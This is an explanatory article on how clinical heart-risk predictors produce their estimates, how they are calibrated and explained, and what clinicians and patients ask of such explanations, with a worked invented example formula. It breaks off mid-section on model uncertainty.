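# Explaining clinical risk predictions: the questions clinicians and patients ask, how tools answer them, and whether the answers help

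## How a heart risk predictor produces its number

A clinical risk predictor is a formula or trained computer model that estimates a probability from facts about a patient. For example, it might use age, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide which patients to offer preventive drugs, which to send for more tests and how soon to see them again. Patients also see the estimates, on a clinic's screen or a public website.

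A patient who hears "12%" may want to know whether that is high, how certain it is, where it came from and what would lower it. A cardiologist may ask which test would settle the matter. Researchers have built explanation tools to answer such questions automatically. Some attribute part of the number to each input, some show how the number changes when an input changes, and some answer typed questions in a chat window. How far to trust these answers depends a good deal on how the predictor produced the number.

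### Future events and present disease

The term "heart risk" is used for two quantities that are easy to confuse because both are percentages. A prognostic model estimates the chance that a person without known heart disease will have an event within a stated time, while a diagnostic model estimates the chance that a person has the disease now.

The scores that guidelines recommend for prevention are prognostic. In their comparison of these scores, van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, list the populations behind each one. Four of them give an idea of the scale:

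| Predictor | Source of the data | Ages | People | Events | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | One long-running US study and its offspring cohort | 30–75 | 8,491 | 1,174 | 10 years |
| SCORE2 | 45 European cohorts | 40–69 | 677,684 | 30,121 | 10 years |
| PREDICT | New Zealand general practices | 30–74 | 401,752 | 15,386 | 5 years |
| PREVENT | 25 US cohorts and medical-record datasets | 30–79 | 3,281,919 | 106,661 | 10 years |

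Machine-learning research on heart disease relies on a much smaller set of records, and those records are diagnostic. *Heart Disease* (1988), a free practice dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, includes 303 patients from the Cleveland Clinic. Each patient has 13 inputs: age, sex, type of chest pain, resting blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and the results of several heart tests, some done during exercise. Smoking is not included. The outcome is whether angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries after an injection of dye, showed a narrowing of more than 50% in any major vessel. In *International application of a new probability algorithm*, Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989) built the original diagnostic model from these patients' data.

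The Cleveland inputs and outcome contain no follow-up, so a model fitted to them cannot estimate anyone's ten-year risk, even if a tool labels its output that way. Doctors had already selected these patients for angiography, and 139 of the 303 (46%) had the disease, so the model's probabilities will probably be far too high for people who walk into a general practice.

### From past patients to a probability

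Developers of a risk predictor first choose an outcome, a time span and a list of inputs. PREDICT, from New Zealand, is a large-scale example. Family doctors there have used the PREDICT software since 2002 to assess cardiovascular risk. Each completed assessment also enrols the patient in a study, which links the record to national databases of hospital admissions and deaths. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, used those links to follow 401,752 people with no earlier cardiovascular disease, of whom 15,386 had a cardiovascular event.

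The PREDICT equations estimate a person's five-year risk of hospital admission or death from heart attack, angina, stroke, mini-stroke, heart failure or disease of the leg arteries. Only 56% of the events would have counted under the narrower definition in the American equations of the time, which covered heart attack, coronary death and stroke. PREDICT uses five years because New Zealand's guidelines do and because most trials of preventive treatment last about that long. A 5% risk from PREDICT is therefore not directly comparable with a 5% risk from SCORE2.

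PREDICT has 12 inputs besides sex: age, ethnicity, the deprivation level of the patient's neighbourhood, smoking, family history, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diabetes, systolic blood pressure, the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and whether the patient takes each of three classes of drug. The researchers fixed this list before fitting any model. An input must also be something the doctor can know before the outcome. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) traces the high reported accuracy of models built on a large US telephone survey to two inputs that date from after the diagnosis. Without those inputs, a simple transparent model did as well as the more complex ones.

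The next step is fitting, in which a computer searches for the set of weights, one per input, that best matches what happened to the past patients. Pylypchuk and colleagues used Cox regression, which suits records of unequal length (only a third of their patients had five years of follow-up or more). In a Cox model, each input multiplies the hazard, the rate at which events occur at any moment. The researchers fitted separate models for women and men, in which current smoking multiplies a woman's hazard by 1.86 and a man's by 1.66.

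Once the weights are set, calculating a risk takes only arithmetic. The paper's example is a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes who used to smoke. Her systolic pressure is 135, her cholesterol ratio is 5, and she takes blood pressure tablets. Diabetes adds 0.54 to her total, the tablets 0.34, cholesterol 0.16, past smoking 0.09 and blood pressure 0.08. Age subtracts 0.09 because she is about a year younger than the average woman in the study. A few very small terms bring the sum to 1.13. Raising *e* to that power gives 3.09, so her hazard is about three times that of the model's baseline woman, who has a 98.3% chance of going five years without an event. Raising 0.983 to the power 3.09 gives 0.949, so her five-year risk is 5.1%.

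Doctors use the PREDICT equations. New Zealand's national guidance, *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment and Management for Primary Care* (2018), adopted them for people aged 30 to 74. *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* reports that when Australian experts looked for a new equation, PREDICT met seven of their eight criteria, more than any other candidate.

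Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible calculation, often the combined output of hundreds of small decision trees. They improve predictions only slightly on tabular data. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) review the evidence from heart surgery in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*. In the large comparison they find most instructive, with more than 220,000 patients, tree-based models scored about 0.83 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the established regression score scored about 0.82. A plain weighted formula is therefore a fair stand-in for what clinics use.

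### Thresholds, calibration and discrimination

Before a probability can guide action, someone has to set a decision threshold, the level above which to treat or test. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (Bezerra, Viana and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Framingham score with thresholds at 6% and 20%, which separate low, moderate and high risk. Clinicians add up points from a printed table. A man gets 4 points for smoking, 3 for diabetes and 14 for being in his early seventies. A total of 14 points means a risk of 18.4% and a total of 15 means 21.6%, so a single point can move a man from moderate to high risk. The 20% threshold reflects a judgement about when the benefits of treatment outweigh its harms and costs, not a change in his arteries at that level.

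Thresholds only make sense if the predicted risks match how often the event actually happens, which is called calibration. If 200 people each get a predicted risk of 20% and about 40 of them go on to have the event, the predictor is well calibrated at that level. If only 25 do, the observed frequency is 12.5%, and the prediction was 60% too high in relative terms.

Discrimination is a separate measure of how well the model ranks people who have the event above people who do not. For example, a model might predict risks of 30% and 12% for two people who have events, and 5%, 10% and 20% for three people who do not. These people form six pairs of one person with an event and one without. The person with the event has the higher prediction in five of the six pairs (the exception is 12% against 20%). The C statistic, also known as the AUC when the outcome is yes or no, is the share of pairs ranked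 correctly, here 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5. Halving all five predictions would not change the ranking or the C statistic, although every predicted risk would be half its former size.

Pylypchuk and colleagues tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, the score US guidelines then recommended, on their own patients. The equations ranked patients by risk nearly as well as PREDICT did, with a C statistic of 0.71 compared with 0.73. But they overestimated risk by 41% in men and 62% in women, while PREDICT's predictions stayed within half a percentage point of the observed risk in every tenth of the population. PREDICT had the advantage of being tested on the population that supplied its weights, though a check on separate regions gave similar results. Overestimating risk can push people over the threshold for treatment. In a preliminary analysis of patients who met the US criteria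 for blood pressure treatment, the original equations classed 30–50% more people as eligible than a corrected version did.

Van Daalen and colleagues explain why scores so often rank patients similarly but give them different risks. The effect of a risk factor, relative to not having it, is much the same across countries and decades, but average risk varies, and every score has some population's average built into it. Event rates have fallen in many rich countries, so older scores increasingly overestimate risk there. The usual repair, recalibration, keeps the weights and replaces the average, but it does not always remove the error. The recalibrated American equations still gave figures that were too high for the New Zealanders at greatest risk.

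### A patient for the rest of the way

The following formula is invented. Its weights are round numbers of a plausible size, no one should use it on a real person, and it will serve as the running example from here on. It gives the log-odds of a cardiovascular event within ten years:

log-odds = −2.5 + 0.08 × (age − 60) + 0.02 × (systolic pressure − 130) + 0.7 (if a smoker) + 0.25 × (cholesterol in mmol/L − 5)

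The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians like this scale because log-odds can be any number, so contributions can be added together and the total always converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

The patient is a 65-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 150 and a cholesterol of 6. Age adds 0.40, pressure 0.40, smoking 0.70 and cholesterol 0.25, which raises the log-odds from −2.5 to −0.75. The odds are *e* to the power −0.75, or 0.47, and the risk is 0.47/1.47, or 32%. The reference person is a 60-year-old non-smoker with a systolic pressure of 130 and a cholesterol of 5. Every term except the first is then zero, so the log-odds are −2.5 and the risk is 7.6%. Only the patient's risk is above a threshold of 20%.

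### What an explanation is about

The whole calculation fits on one line, but it gives more than one answer to how much of the patient's risk comes from smoking. Adding smoking to the reference person's profile raises the predicted risk from 7.6% to 14.2%, or about 7 points. Removing it from the patient's profile lowers the predicted risk from 32% to 19%, or 13 points. The weight for smoking is 0.7 in both cases, but how many percentage points it changes the predicted risk by depends on the person's other characteristics. The formula alone does not settle which answer the patient should get.

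Real formulas are harder to follow. SCORE2 has only five inputs besides sex, and its developers have published every coefficient, but the weighted sum is nested inside several layers of logarithms and exponentials. In *Petal-X*, Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues (2024) present a visual aid they designed for SCORE2 and argue that printing the equation does not help a lay audience. Drawing on existing tools and conversations with health professionals, they concluded that users need to know the risk itself, how much each factor contributes, and what the risk would be if a factor changed.

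An answer to any of these questions is an explanation of the model. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model for a given audience and purpose, and requires it to be accurate to the model. This doesn't test whether the model is accurate about the world, and a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong".

If the 55-year-old woman is entered into PREDICT as taking no blood pressure tablets, with everything else unchanged, her predicted risk drops from 5.1% to about 3.8%. "The tablets raise your predicted risk" is therefore a correct explanation of the model, but it would be terrible advice. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at higher risk, so in the data the prescription is a marker of higher risk, a pattern that epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The weight given to the tablets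 improves the prediction but doesn't show what would happen if she stopped taking them.

In that case the model is at least sound. The Cleveland data have a worse problem, which became known only in November 2026. Their documentation lists four types of chest pain, from code 1, typical angina (the classic pain of narrowed coronary arteries), to code 4, no symptoms. Read that way, 73% of the patients without symptoms had coronary disease, against 30% of those with typical angina, the opposite of what cardiologists would expect. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) shows that the labels run in the wrong order. The chest-pain table of the original 1986 study matches the file in 15 of 16 groups if the codes are reversed, and in none if they are not. At the three other hospitals in the collection, where the raw records survive, 93–96% of patients with code 4 had all three classic features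 of angina.

Pattabhi then checked how published papers had interpreted the variable, using a sample of studies that mention SHAP, the most common method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Of 32 papers that stated which way a type of chest pain pushed the risk, 25 got the direction wrong, and 22 of those errors came from the labels. (The search required the word "asymptomatic", so the share may be lower in the wider literature.) Nine papers also gave a medical reason, for instance that severe heart disease often has few symptoms. The attribution method may have worked correctly, since code 4 does push the model's output up. Checking accuracy would not have caught the problem, because a logistic regression gives every patient the same probability under either set of labels.

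## What clinicians and patients ask about a prediction

Researchers studying what people want explained first asked designers of AI products, and later clinicians and patients. The studies are small, with four to 36 participants, most of whom reacted to a mock-up or an imagined tool rather than one they used at work. Their findings still overlap a good deal. People ask why a prediction came out as it did, the question most explanation tools are designed to answer. But many of their other questions are about the patient or the next step, and the model often doesn't contain the information needed to answer those.

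### A list that began with the methods

The best-known list of these questions is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) derived it from existing explanation methods by identifying the questions each method could answer, and grouped the questions into nine categories. Four concern the system as a whole: what data it learned from, what its output means, how well it performs and how it works. The other five concern a single prediction: why this result, why not another, what if an input were different, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without changing the result.

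They then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM about the questions their products' users ask. Of the 170 questions they collected, 124 fitted the nine categories. Some of the rest made sense for only one product. Others were about what a term meant, how the system would change over time or how other people had fared with it. "Why" questions often ranked at the top. Only three were about what would happen if something were different, perhaps because few products offered that kind of explanation and users did not know they could ask for it.

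The designers reported their users' questions second-hand, and they all worked for one company. One designer, who worked on a tool for doctors, doubted the whole approach. The designer said that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", because they already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around that choice.

A year later, in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) asked nine doctors and research nurses to imagine a system that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They came up with 54 questions for it. All nine asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked how to lower the risk, a question that had hardly come up among the designers. Five asked about the training data, mainly out of concern that their own patients might differ from the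 people in it. Four asked about performance. They wanted to know which patients the model did worse on, and nobody asked for a standard measure such as the C statistic.

The project team's first attempt to answer "how do I lower the risk?" failed. The team used a method that finds the inputs whose change would most alter the prediction, and the resulting list included mood disorders and past emergency visits, which cannot be undone. One participant, who wanted suggestions that were plausible and affordable to act on, said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The team then barred the method from suggesting unchangeable inputs and, with help from medical experts, linked the remaining ones to actions a clinician could take. "Pneumonia risk" led to an order form for the vaccine, and "smoking" to programmes for quitting. The useful part of the answer came from the experts, because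 the model had no information about vaccines or support programmes.

### What clinicians ask for

How much explanation clinicians want depends on how much time they have. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto, all familiar with machine learning. The intensive care doctors imagined an unexpected alarm warning that a patient's heart was about to stop. The emergency doctors imagined a high urgency score for a patient who looked well.

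Both groups wanted to know which of the patient's features had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was, and the intensive care doctors asked what had changed in the patient's condition. An explanation was useful if it helped them decide whether to check on the patient, order another laboratory test or intervene. For example, pointing out that age carries a lot of weight in the model doesn't help if the follow-up is the same at every age. Intensive care doctors had no time for examples of similar patients or counterfactual explanations, which list small changes in the inputs that would have led to a different prediction.

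Seven years later, intensive care clinicians in Australia asked for much the same. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs would trigger the hospital's existing alert system. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. Nine wanted the tool to consider the patient's history and other illnesses, and six wanted some idea of how certain the prediction was. Some suggested that the tool could name specific tests to order. A senior nurse saw little value in citing length of stay to explain a prediction because, she said, everyone knows that long stays bring complications.

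Rahman and colleagues also showed each participant two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second method omitted that vital sign. This bothered the clinicians less than one might expect, because they go to the bedside after an alert whatever reasons come with it, and six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, the alerts in these scenarios were all correct. At work, clinicians don't know in advance whether an alert is correct, so the interviews provide little evidence about the effect of a bad explanation when the alert is wrong.

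Decisions about long-term illness leave more time for questions. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard for people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. It showed the predicted chance of chronic kidney disease within a year, the factors behind the prediction according to SHAP, and relevant passages from a treatment guideline. Four clinicians went through it individually, thinking aloud as if they were about to meet a new patient.

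Most of them wanted the dashboard to separate factors that someone could act on from those that nobody can, such as age. One asked, "What factors can be changed?" They asked whether any of the patient's current drugs could harm the kidneys, and whether the patient's condition ruled out a drug proposed in the guideline. They also wanted to know how long the patient had had diabetes, when a listed diagnosis was made, and whether it was still current.

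Two of their requests show the limits of explaining a model. The clinicians wanted to see the patient's eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and how it had changed over time. The model's only inputs were age group, sex and diagnosis codes, so no explanation of its prediction could have included the eGFR. One clinician, looking at the list of factors, asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease. SHAP can show that a diagnosis code raised the predicted risk, but it can't explain why.

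Interviewees in *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (2025) made the same complaint about missing inputs. The model estimated risk from an electrocardiogram alone, for patients who had undergone a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The display listed high blood pressure, smoking and drinking next to the score, but interviewees wanted such factors, and obesity, to count towards the score itself. Some also wanted to see the effect of the patient's medication.

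In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians from several specialties a bar chart of importance scores, a counterfactual explanation and a set of weighted rules. The interviews suggested that the simplicity of importance scores, which researchers often praise, can make them hard to believe. Some clinicians also worried about taking responsibility for a decision made with AI, even if they trusted the system.

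### What patients ask for, and whether they want a number

Patients have taken part in far fewer of these studies. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year, along with eight health professionals and a group of AI developers. The patients and professionals saw a mock-up of a tool that predicts depression after childbirth and recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%.

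The patients generally wanted to see every factor in the prediction, including those they could not change and sensitive ones such as marital status and body mass index. They asked for plainer wording than medical record labels such as "thyroid preparations". The kidney panel's clinicians wanted the changeable factors highlighted, which makes sense because they were looking for something to treat. A patient, however, may just want to know what the system has on file about her. One professional proposed also showing the factors that lower the risk, because clinicians tend to mention only what is wrong.

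Not all patients find it useful to see the factors behind a prediction. *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model* (Allaart, van Houwelingen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in a Dutch hospital with nine stroke patients and four family carers, and separate ones with eight professionals. The model predicted how well a patient would function after three months and how long rehabilitation would last. A few patients disliked the bar charts of contributing factors because the charts held too much information and the factors could not be changed. These patients may have had less use for a full list because their strokes had already happened and some had trouble reading or concentrating.

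Patients and professionals also disagreed about which outcome to predict. Many of the stroke patients were frightened of having another stroke and wanted to know how likely it was. The professionals saw no need for that prediction, since every patient gets preventive medication regardless. Clinicians have little reason to ask for a prediction that can't change the treatment, but patients may want it for reassurance or to plan ahead.

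Clinicians and patients both ask about accuracy, but in different ways. The clinicians interviewed by Liao and colleagues wanted to know where the model fails. The patients in Benda's study ideally wanted to know how accurate the prediction was for them personally, and one assumed that anything in her patient portal must be accurate for her. Strictly speaking, nobody can measure the accuracy of a probability for one person, because she will either become depressed or not. The closest available measure is calibration among people who resemble her. Patient groups consulted for *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were, to help them choose between options.

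Some patients would rather not have a number. In the stroke groups, some were curious about their prediction, while another participant was content with what the doctor had already said. One patient objected to percentages because nobody can say what 90% really means. Another, considering the example of an 82-year-old with a poor outlook, was unsure about wanting to know in that position. Still, most of the patients and carers did not want professionals to withhold bad results. Among the pregnant and postpartum patients, one wanted to see the result in the portal first, to have time to think, and another thought a doctor should explain it face to face. Some of these patients also feared that a high predicted risk of mental illness could lead to child protection services getting involved.

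Professionals are divided too. In *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis* (2025), they disagreed about whether to tell patients the percentage from a model that estimates the chance that cancer of the womb lining has spread to the lymph nodes. Some patients would want to understand everything, but others might become anxious, and a few professionals wondered whether an exact figure would lead patients to ask for lymph node surgery even when the risk was very low. *From bedside to bench* (2026) recommends asking patients early on if, when and how they want risk information. That seems more sensible than one rule for everyone. Clinicians can also misjudge what patients prefer. In the stroke study, all the professionals preferred the detailed charts to a short text and expected patients to disagree, but most patients preferred the charts too.

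### Seven questions

Most of what these clinicians and patients asked comes down to seven questions, each of which calls for a different quantity:

| Question | What would answer it | Tool that attempts it | What the tool cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the risk? | The probability and its time span, next to the risk of similar people or a decision threshold | The risk predictor and a display of its output | Facts about the patient that are not among the inputs |
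| How sure is the estimate? | A range of plausible probabilities for this patient | An uncertainty interval | Whether this patient will have the event; mistakes in the data |
| Does it hold for people like me? | Calibration among people who resemble the patient | Performance figures by subgroup; a description of the training data | Performance in groups that the data barely cover |
| Why this number? | Each input's share of the gap between the patient's prediction and the reference person's | Feature attribution, such as SHAP | Whether the input causes the disease |
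| What can change? | The risk if the patient really made the change (a prediction under intervention) | A what-if query, in which the user edits an input; a counterfactual explanation | Whether the real change would have the same effect as the edit; whether the patient can manage it |
| Which test next? | How far each possible result would move the probability, and whether it would cross a threshold | A ranking of tests by their expected effect on the prediction | The test's discomfort and delay; tests missing from the training data |
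| What should I do? | The benefits and harms of each option, weighted by what matters to the patient | A guideline search; a decision aid | The patient's priorities; treatment effects, unless someone adds them from trials |

The tools come closest to answering "why this number?", provided the person is asking about the model and not the disease. When people ask "what can change?", they want to know about their own future after quitting smoking, for example, but editing an input gives the model's prediction for a different patient, such as one who never smoked.

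The evidence is stronger for some of these questions than for others. Nearly every study found that people ask "why?" and "what can change?". The evidence for "which test next?" comes mainly from the two sets of interviews in intensive and emergency care, where clinicians mentioned further tests as something a good explanation should lead to.

### Why "what should I do?" goes beyond the model

Benda and colleagues' mock-up showed a risk of 32%, just above the 30% threshold. One patient assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75% or 80% and wondered what happened to the people in the middle. A health professional understood that 32% was above the threshold but asked, "what do I do with this information?", unsure whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or the psychiatrist. A list of the factors behind the 32% would not have answered either question.

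The invented heart patient introduced earlier also has a risk of 32%, over ten years, but that figure doesn't show how much treatment would help. Suppose trials found that a preventive drug lowers the risk of an event by a quarter, whatever the starting level. The patient's risk would drop from 32% to 24%. Out of 100 such patients who took the drug for ten years, 8 would avoid an event because of it, 24 would have one anyway, and 68 would not have had one even without it.

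Whether that is worth it depends on how much the patient minds the daily tablets and the side effects. One way to measure this is to ask how much extra risk the patient would accept to avoid the drug. The drug lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, so a patient who would accept only 2 extra points should take it, and one who would accept 10 should not. The right decision differs between these two patients even though they have the same prediction and the same explanation.

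The same reasoning gives each person a decision threshold. The drug is worth taking if the risk, multiplied by the fraction of it that the drug removes, is greater than the extra risk the person would accept to avoid the drug. The threshold is therefore the acceptable extra risk divided by that fraction:

- 2 points / 0.25 = 8%
- 5 points / 0.25 = 20%
- 10 points / 0.25 = 40%

A guideline that recommends this drug to everyone above 20% in effect assumes that everyone would accept 5 extra points of risk to avoid it. That may be a reasonable average, but it is a judgement about what people value, which a risk predictor cannot derive from patient data. Similarly, most of the professionals who discussed the lymph node model agreed that the acceptable risk could differ from patient to patient, depending on their preferences, stage of life, other illnesses and how the treatment would affect their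 quality of life.

The drug's effect also has to come from outside the model because, as with the blood pressure tablets in PREDICT, a weight does not show what a treatment does.

Chari and colleagues tried to fill the gap by having early language models search a diabetes guideline for relevant passages. With the best of these models, the top-ranked passage was relevant for slightly less than half of 71 questions about diagnoses. Newer models would probably find the right passage more often, but the right passage doesn't always answer the question. For a sample question about what can be done for high blood pressure, the passage returned recommends that doctor and patient set a blood pressure target together, based on the patient's cardiovascular risk, possible drug side effects and the patient's preferences.

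## How high the risk is and how certain the estimate is

A risk of 32% means little to the invented heart patient without a time span and something to compare it with. Risk tools present the number in several formats, and the same formula yields all of these:

| Format | What the patient sees | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 32% within ten years | The figure needed to work out the benefit of a treatment | Whether 32% is unusual |
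| Frequency | 32 of 100 people like this | A reminder that the number describes a group | Which facts make people "like this" |
| Relative risk | 4.2 times the reference person's risk | A comparison | The starting level (4.2 times a tiny risk is still small) |
| Colour band | Red, meaning above 20% | A link to a recommended action | The difference between 21% and 60% |
| Heart age | 82, for a patient aged 65 | A familiar scale | The probability, and the choice of comparison |

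A short time span makes any risk look small. If events came at a steady rate, a 32% risk over ten years would be 18% over five years and about 4% over the next year. PREVENT also estimates a 30-year risk for younger adults, according to the American Heart Association's *What PREVENT can tell you about heart disease risk* (2026).

Relative risks depend on the person chosen for comparison. The reference person is 60, so part of the "4.2 times" is due to age. A 65-year-old non-smoker with the reference person's blood pressure and cholesterol has a risk of 11%, and the patient's risk is 2.9 times that.

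Comparing people with their peers can also be falsely reassuring. Researchers at Northwestern University built a calculator that ranks a person's 30-year PREVENT risk among people of the same age and sex. The median risk at age 45 is 16% for men and 10% for women, according to *New heart percentile calculator helps young adults grasp their long term risk* (2025). A 45-year-old man with the median risk is average for his age and sex, but he still has about a one in six chance of a heart attack, heart failure or stroke by age 75.

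Colour bands lose detail, and the charts that use them often round the inputs as well. According to *Petal-X*, the printed SCORE2 charts group age in steps of five years, systolic pressure in steps of 20 and cholesterol in steps of 1, and show the risk at the middle of each group. A chart made this way from the invented formula could show the patient a risk of 39%, the risk for age 67 and a cholesterol of 6.5. The SCORE2 colours also depend on age, so the same percentage can have a different colour for an older person. The charts still rank people in nearly the same order as the full equation, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

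Replacing the number with a word such as "high" makes people more likely to misread the risk. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how closely 1,202 people's readings of probabilities matched a fixed scheme of terms. Their readings matched the scheme better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

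### Percentages or "32 of 100"

Experiments on single risks don't show that frequencies are consistently easier to understand than percentages, although advice on risk communication often favours frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on explaining fracture risk, describes "X out of 100 people like you" as consistently easier to understand than a percentage. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles and judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient. In one of the more credible experiments, readers picked percentages out of a table about a drug more easily than rates such as "12 per 1,000". Two other experiments contradicted each other. People recalled rates slightly better in one and performed better with percentages in the other.

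Part of the disagreement is probably about terms. Ancker and colleagues use "natural frequencies" only for sets of linked counts, such as how many of 1,000 people have a disease and how many of those test positive. The fracture article's evidence that even children can reason with frequencies comes from problems of that kind, where the reader has to combine several probabilities. A patient who sees only "32%" has nothing to combine, so changing it to "32 of 100 people like you" probably won't make the number much easier to grasp. The change may still be worth making because the new wording names the group.

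The evidence is stronger for some smaller design choices. People recall a risk better when it is shown with rows of human figures than with rows of blocks, and when it is given as a whole number than with decimals. A tool should therefore show 32% rather than 32.1%. The decimal would also suggest a precision that no risk predictor has.

### Heart age

A patient's heart age is the age at which someone with ideal risk factors would have the same risk. If the reference person's blood pressure and cholesterol count as ideal, the patient's log-odds are 1.75 above that person's. Each year of age adds 0.08, so the reference person would reach the patient's risk in another 22 years, and the patient's heart age is 82. If the ideal is instead a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol of 4, the heart age is 87.5, although the patient's risk is still 32%.

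Real calculators disagree in the same way. *Should heart age calculators be used alongside absolute cardiovascular disease risk assessment?* (Bonner, Bell and colleagues, 2018) compares the results from two national websites for a 57-year-old woman with raised cholesterol and no other risk factors. The New Zealand site gave her a heart age of 64 and a five-year risk of 4%, which put her below the threshold for medication. The British site gave her a lower heart age, 60, and a ten-year risk of 5%, but also a message that she might need drugs for both cholesterol and blood pressure. A heart age can't convey how likely she is to benefit from treatment. According to a separate decision aid, if 100 people like her took a cholesterol drug for ten years, one would avoid a heart attack, three would have one anyway, and 96 would not have had one even without the drug.

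Heart ages above a person's real age are also very common. Bonner and colleagues report that 79% of the first 1.4 million people to use the British tool got one. A newer American calculator based on PREVENT, tested in a sample of more than 14,000 adults without cardiovascular disease, gave heart ages that were on average 6.4 years above real age for men and 3.7 years for women (Becker's ASC, *AMA unveils tool to calculate 'heart age'*).

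People do remember a heart age. Bonner, Batcup and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication*, reviewed five online experiments, with 5,514 participants, that compared it with a percentage. In an Australian experiment with 570 people, 32% of those given a heart age recalled their exact result two weeks later, against 16% of those given a percentage. But they were also more likely to think their risk was moderate or high, when most of the participants were at low risk, and they found the result less credible. Heart age makes a risk more memorable and more alarming, and for people at low risk the alarm is a mistake. (Whether it changes what they do is a separate question.)

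### What would remain uncertain with a perfect model

Suppose the invented formula is perfectly calibrated, so that 32 of every 100 people with this patient's values have an event within ten years. The patient still can't know whether they will be one of the 32. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the probability itself, such as whether it is 32% or 20%, is epistemic, and better data or a better model can reduce it.

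It is hard to separate how high a risk is from how certain the estimate is, because a person doesn't have one true risk. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a predicted risk is the frequency of the event among people with the same input values, and that every person belongs to many such groups. Suppose 32 of 100 similar patients have an event: 22 of the 50 with a family history of heart disease and 10 of the 50 without. A model that ignores family history gives all of them a risk of 32%, while a model that includes it gives 44% to those with a family history and 20% to those without. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but a patient without a family history is well above a 20% threshold in the first and exactly on it in the second.

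### Too few patients

Even if everyone agreed on the inputs and the type of formula, the weights would depend on which patients were in the data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They used bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats. It then rebuilds the model from scratch and records the new model's prediction for each person. They repeated this 500 times. The spread of one person's predictions shows how much that person's estimated risk depends on which patients were sampled.

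For a person with an original prediction of 20%, nearly all of the models rebuilt using data from 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 had died, predicted a risk between 15% and 25%. With 500 patients and 35 deaths, the range was about 0% to 80%. The C statistic did not reflect this difference, as it was 0.80 for the large dataset and 0.82 for the small one.

The uncertainty also varies from patient to patient within a single model, because some combinations of inputs are rare. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes expressing this uncertainty as the number of similar patients a prediction is effectively based on. For the invented patient, a prediction of 32% based on 1,000 similar people would have a 95% interval of about 29% to 35%. With 100 people the interval would be about 23% to 41%, and with ten it would be roughly 10% to 60%. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a tool could withhold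 predictions when the number is below ten, which seems a very low threshold.

### Equally good models that disagree

National heart scores use data from so many people that sampling error almost disappears. But the intervals statisticians usually calculate assume the developers chose the right model, and other reasonable choices can change a person's estimated risk far more than sampling error does.

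Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested this on the records of about 3.9 million patients in England. They built a series of models, starting with the inputs of QRISK2, the score that English family doctors then used. They added the inputs of its successor, QRISK3, then others such as anxiety, alcohol abuse and frequent prescriptions, then the calendar year and the region. Finally, they replaced the QRISK calculator's method for handling a missing blood pressure or cholesterol value, which is to fill in the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

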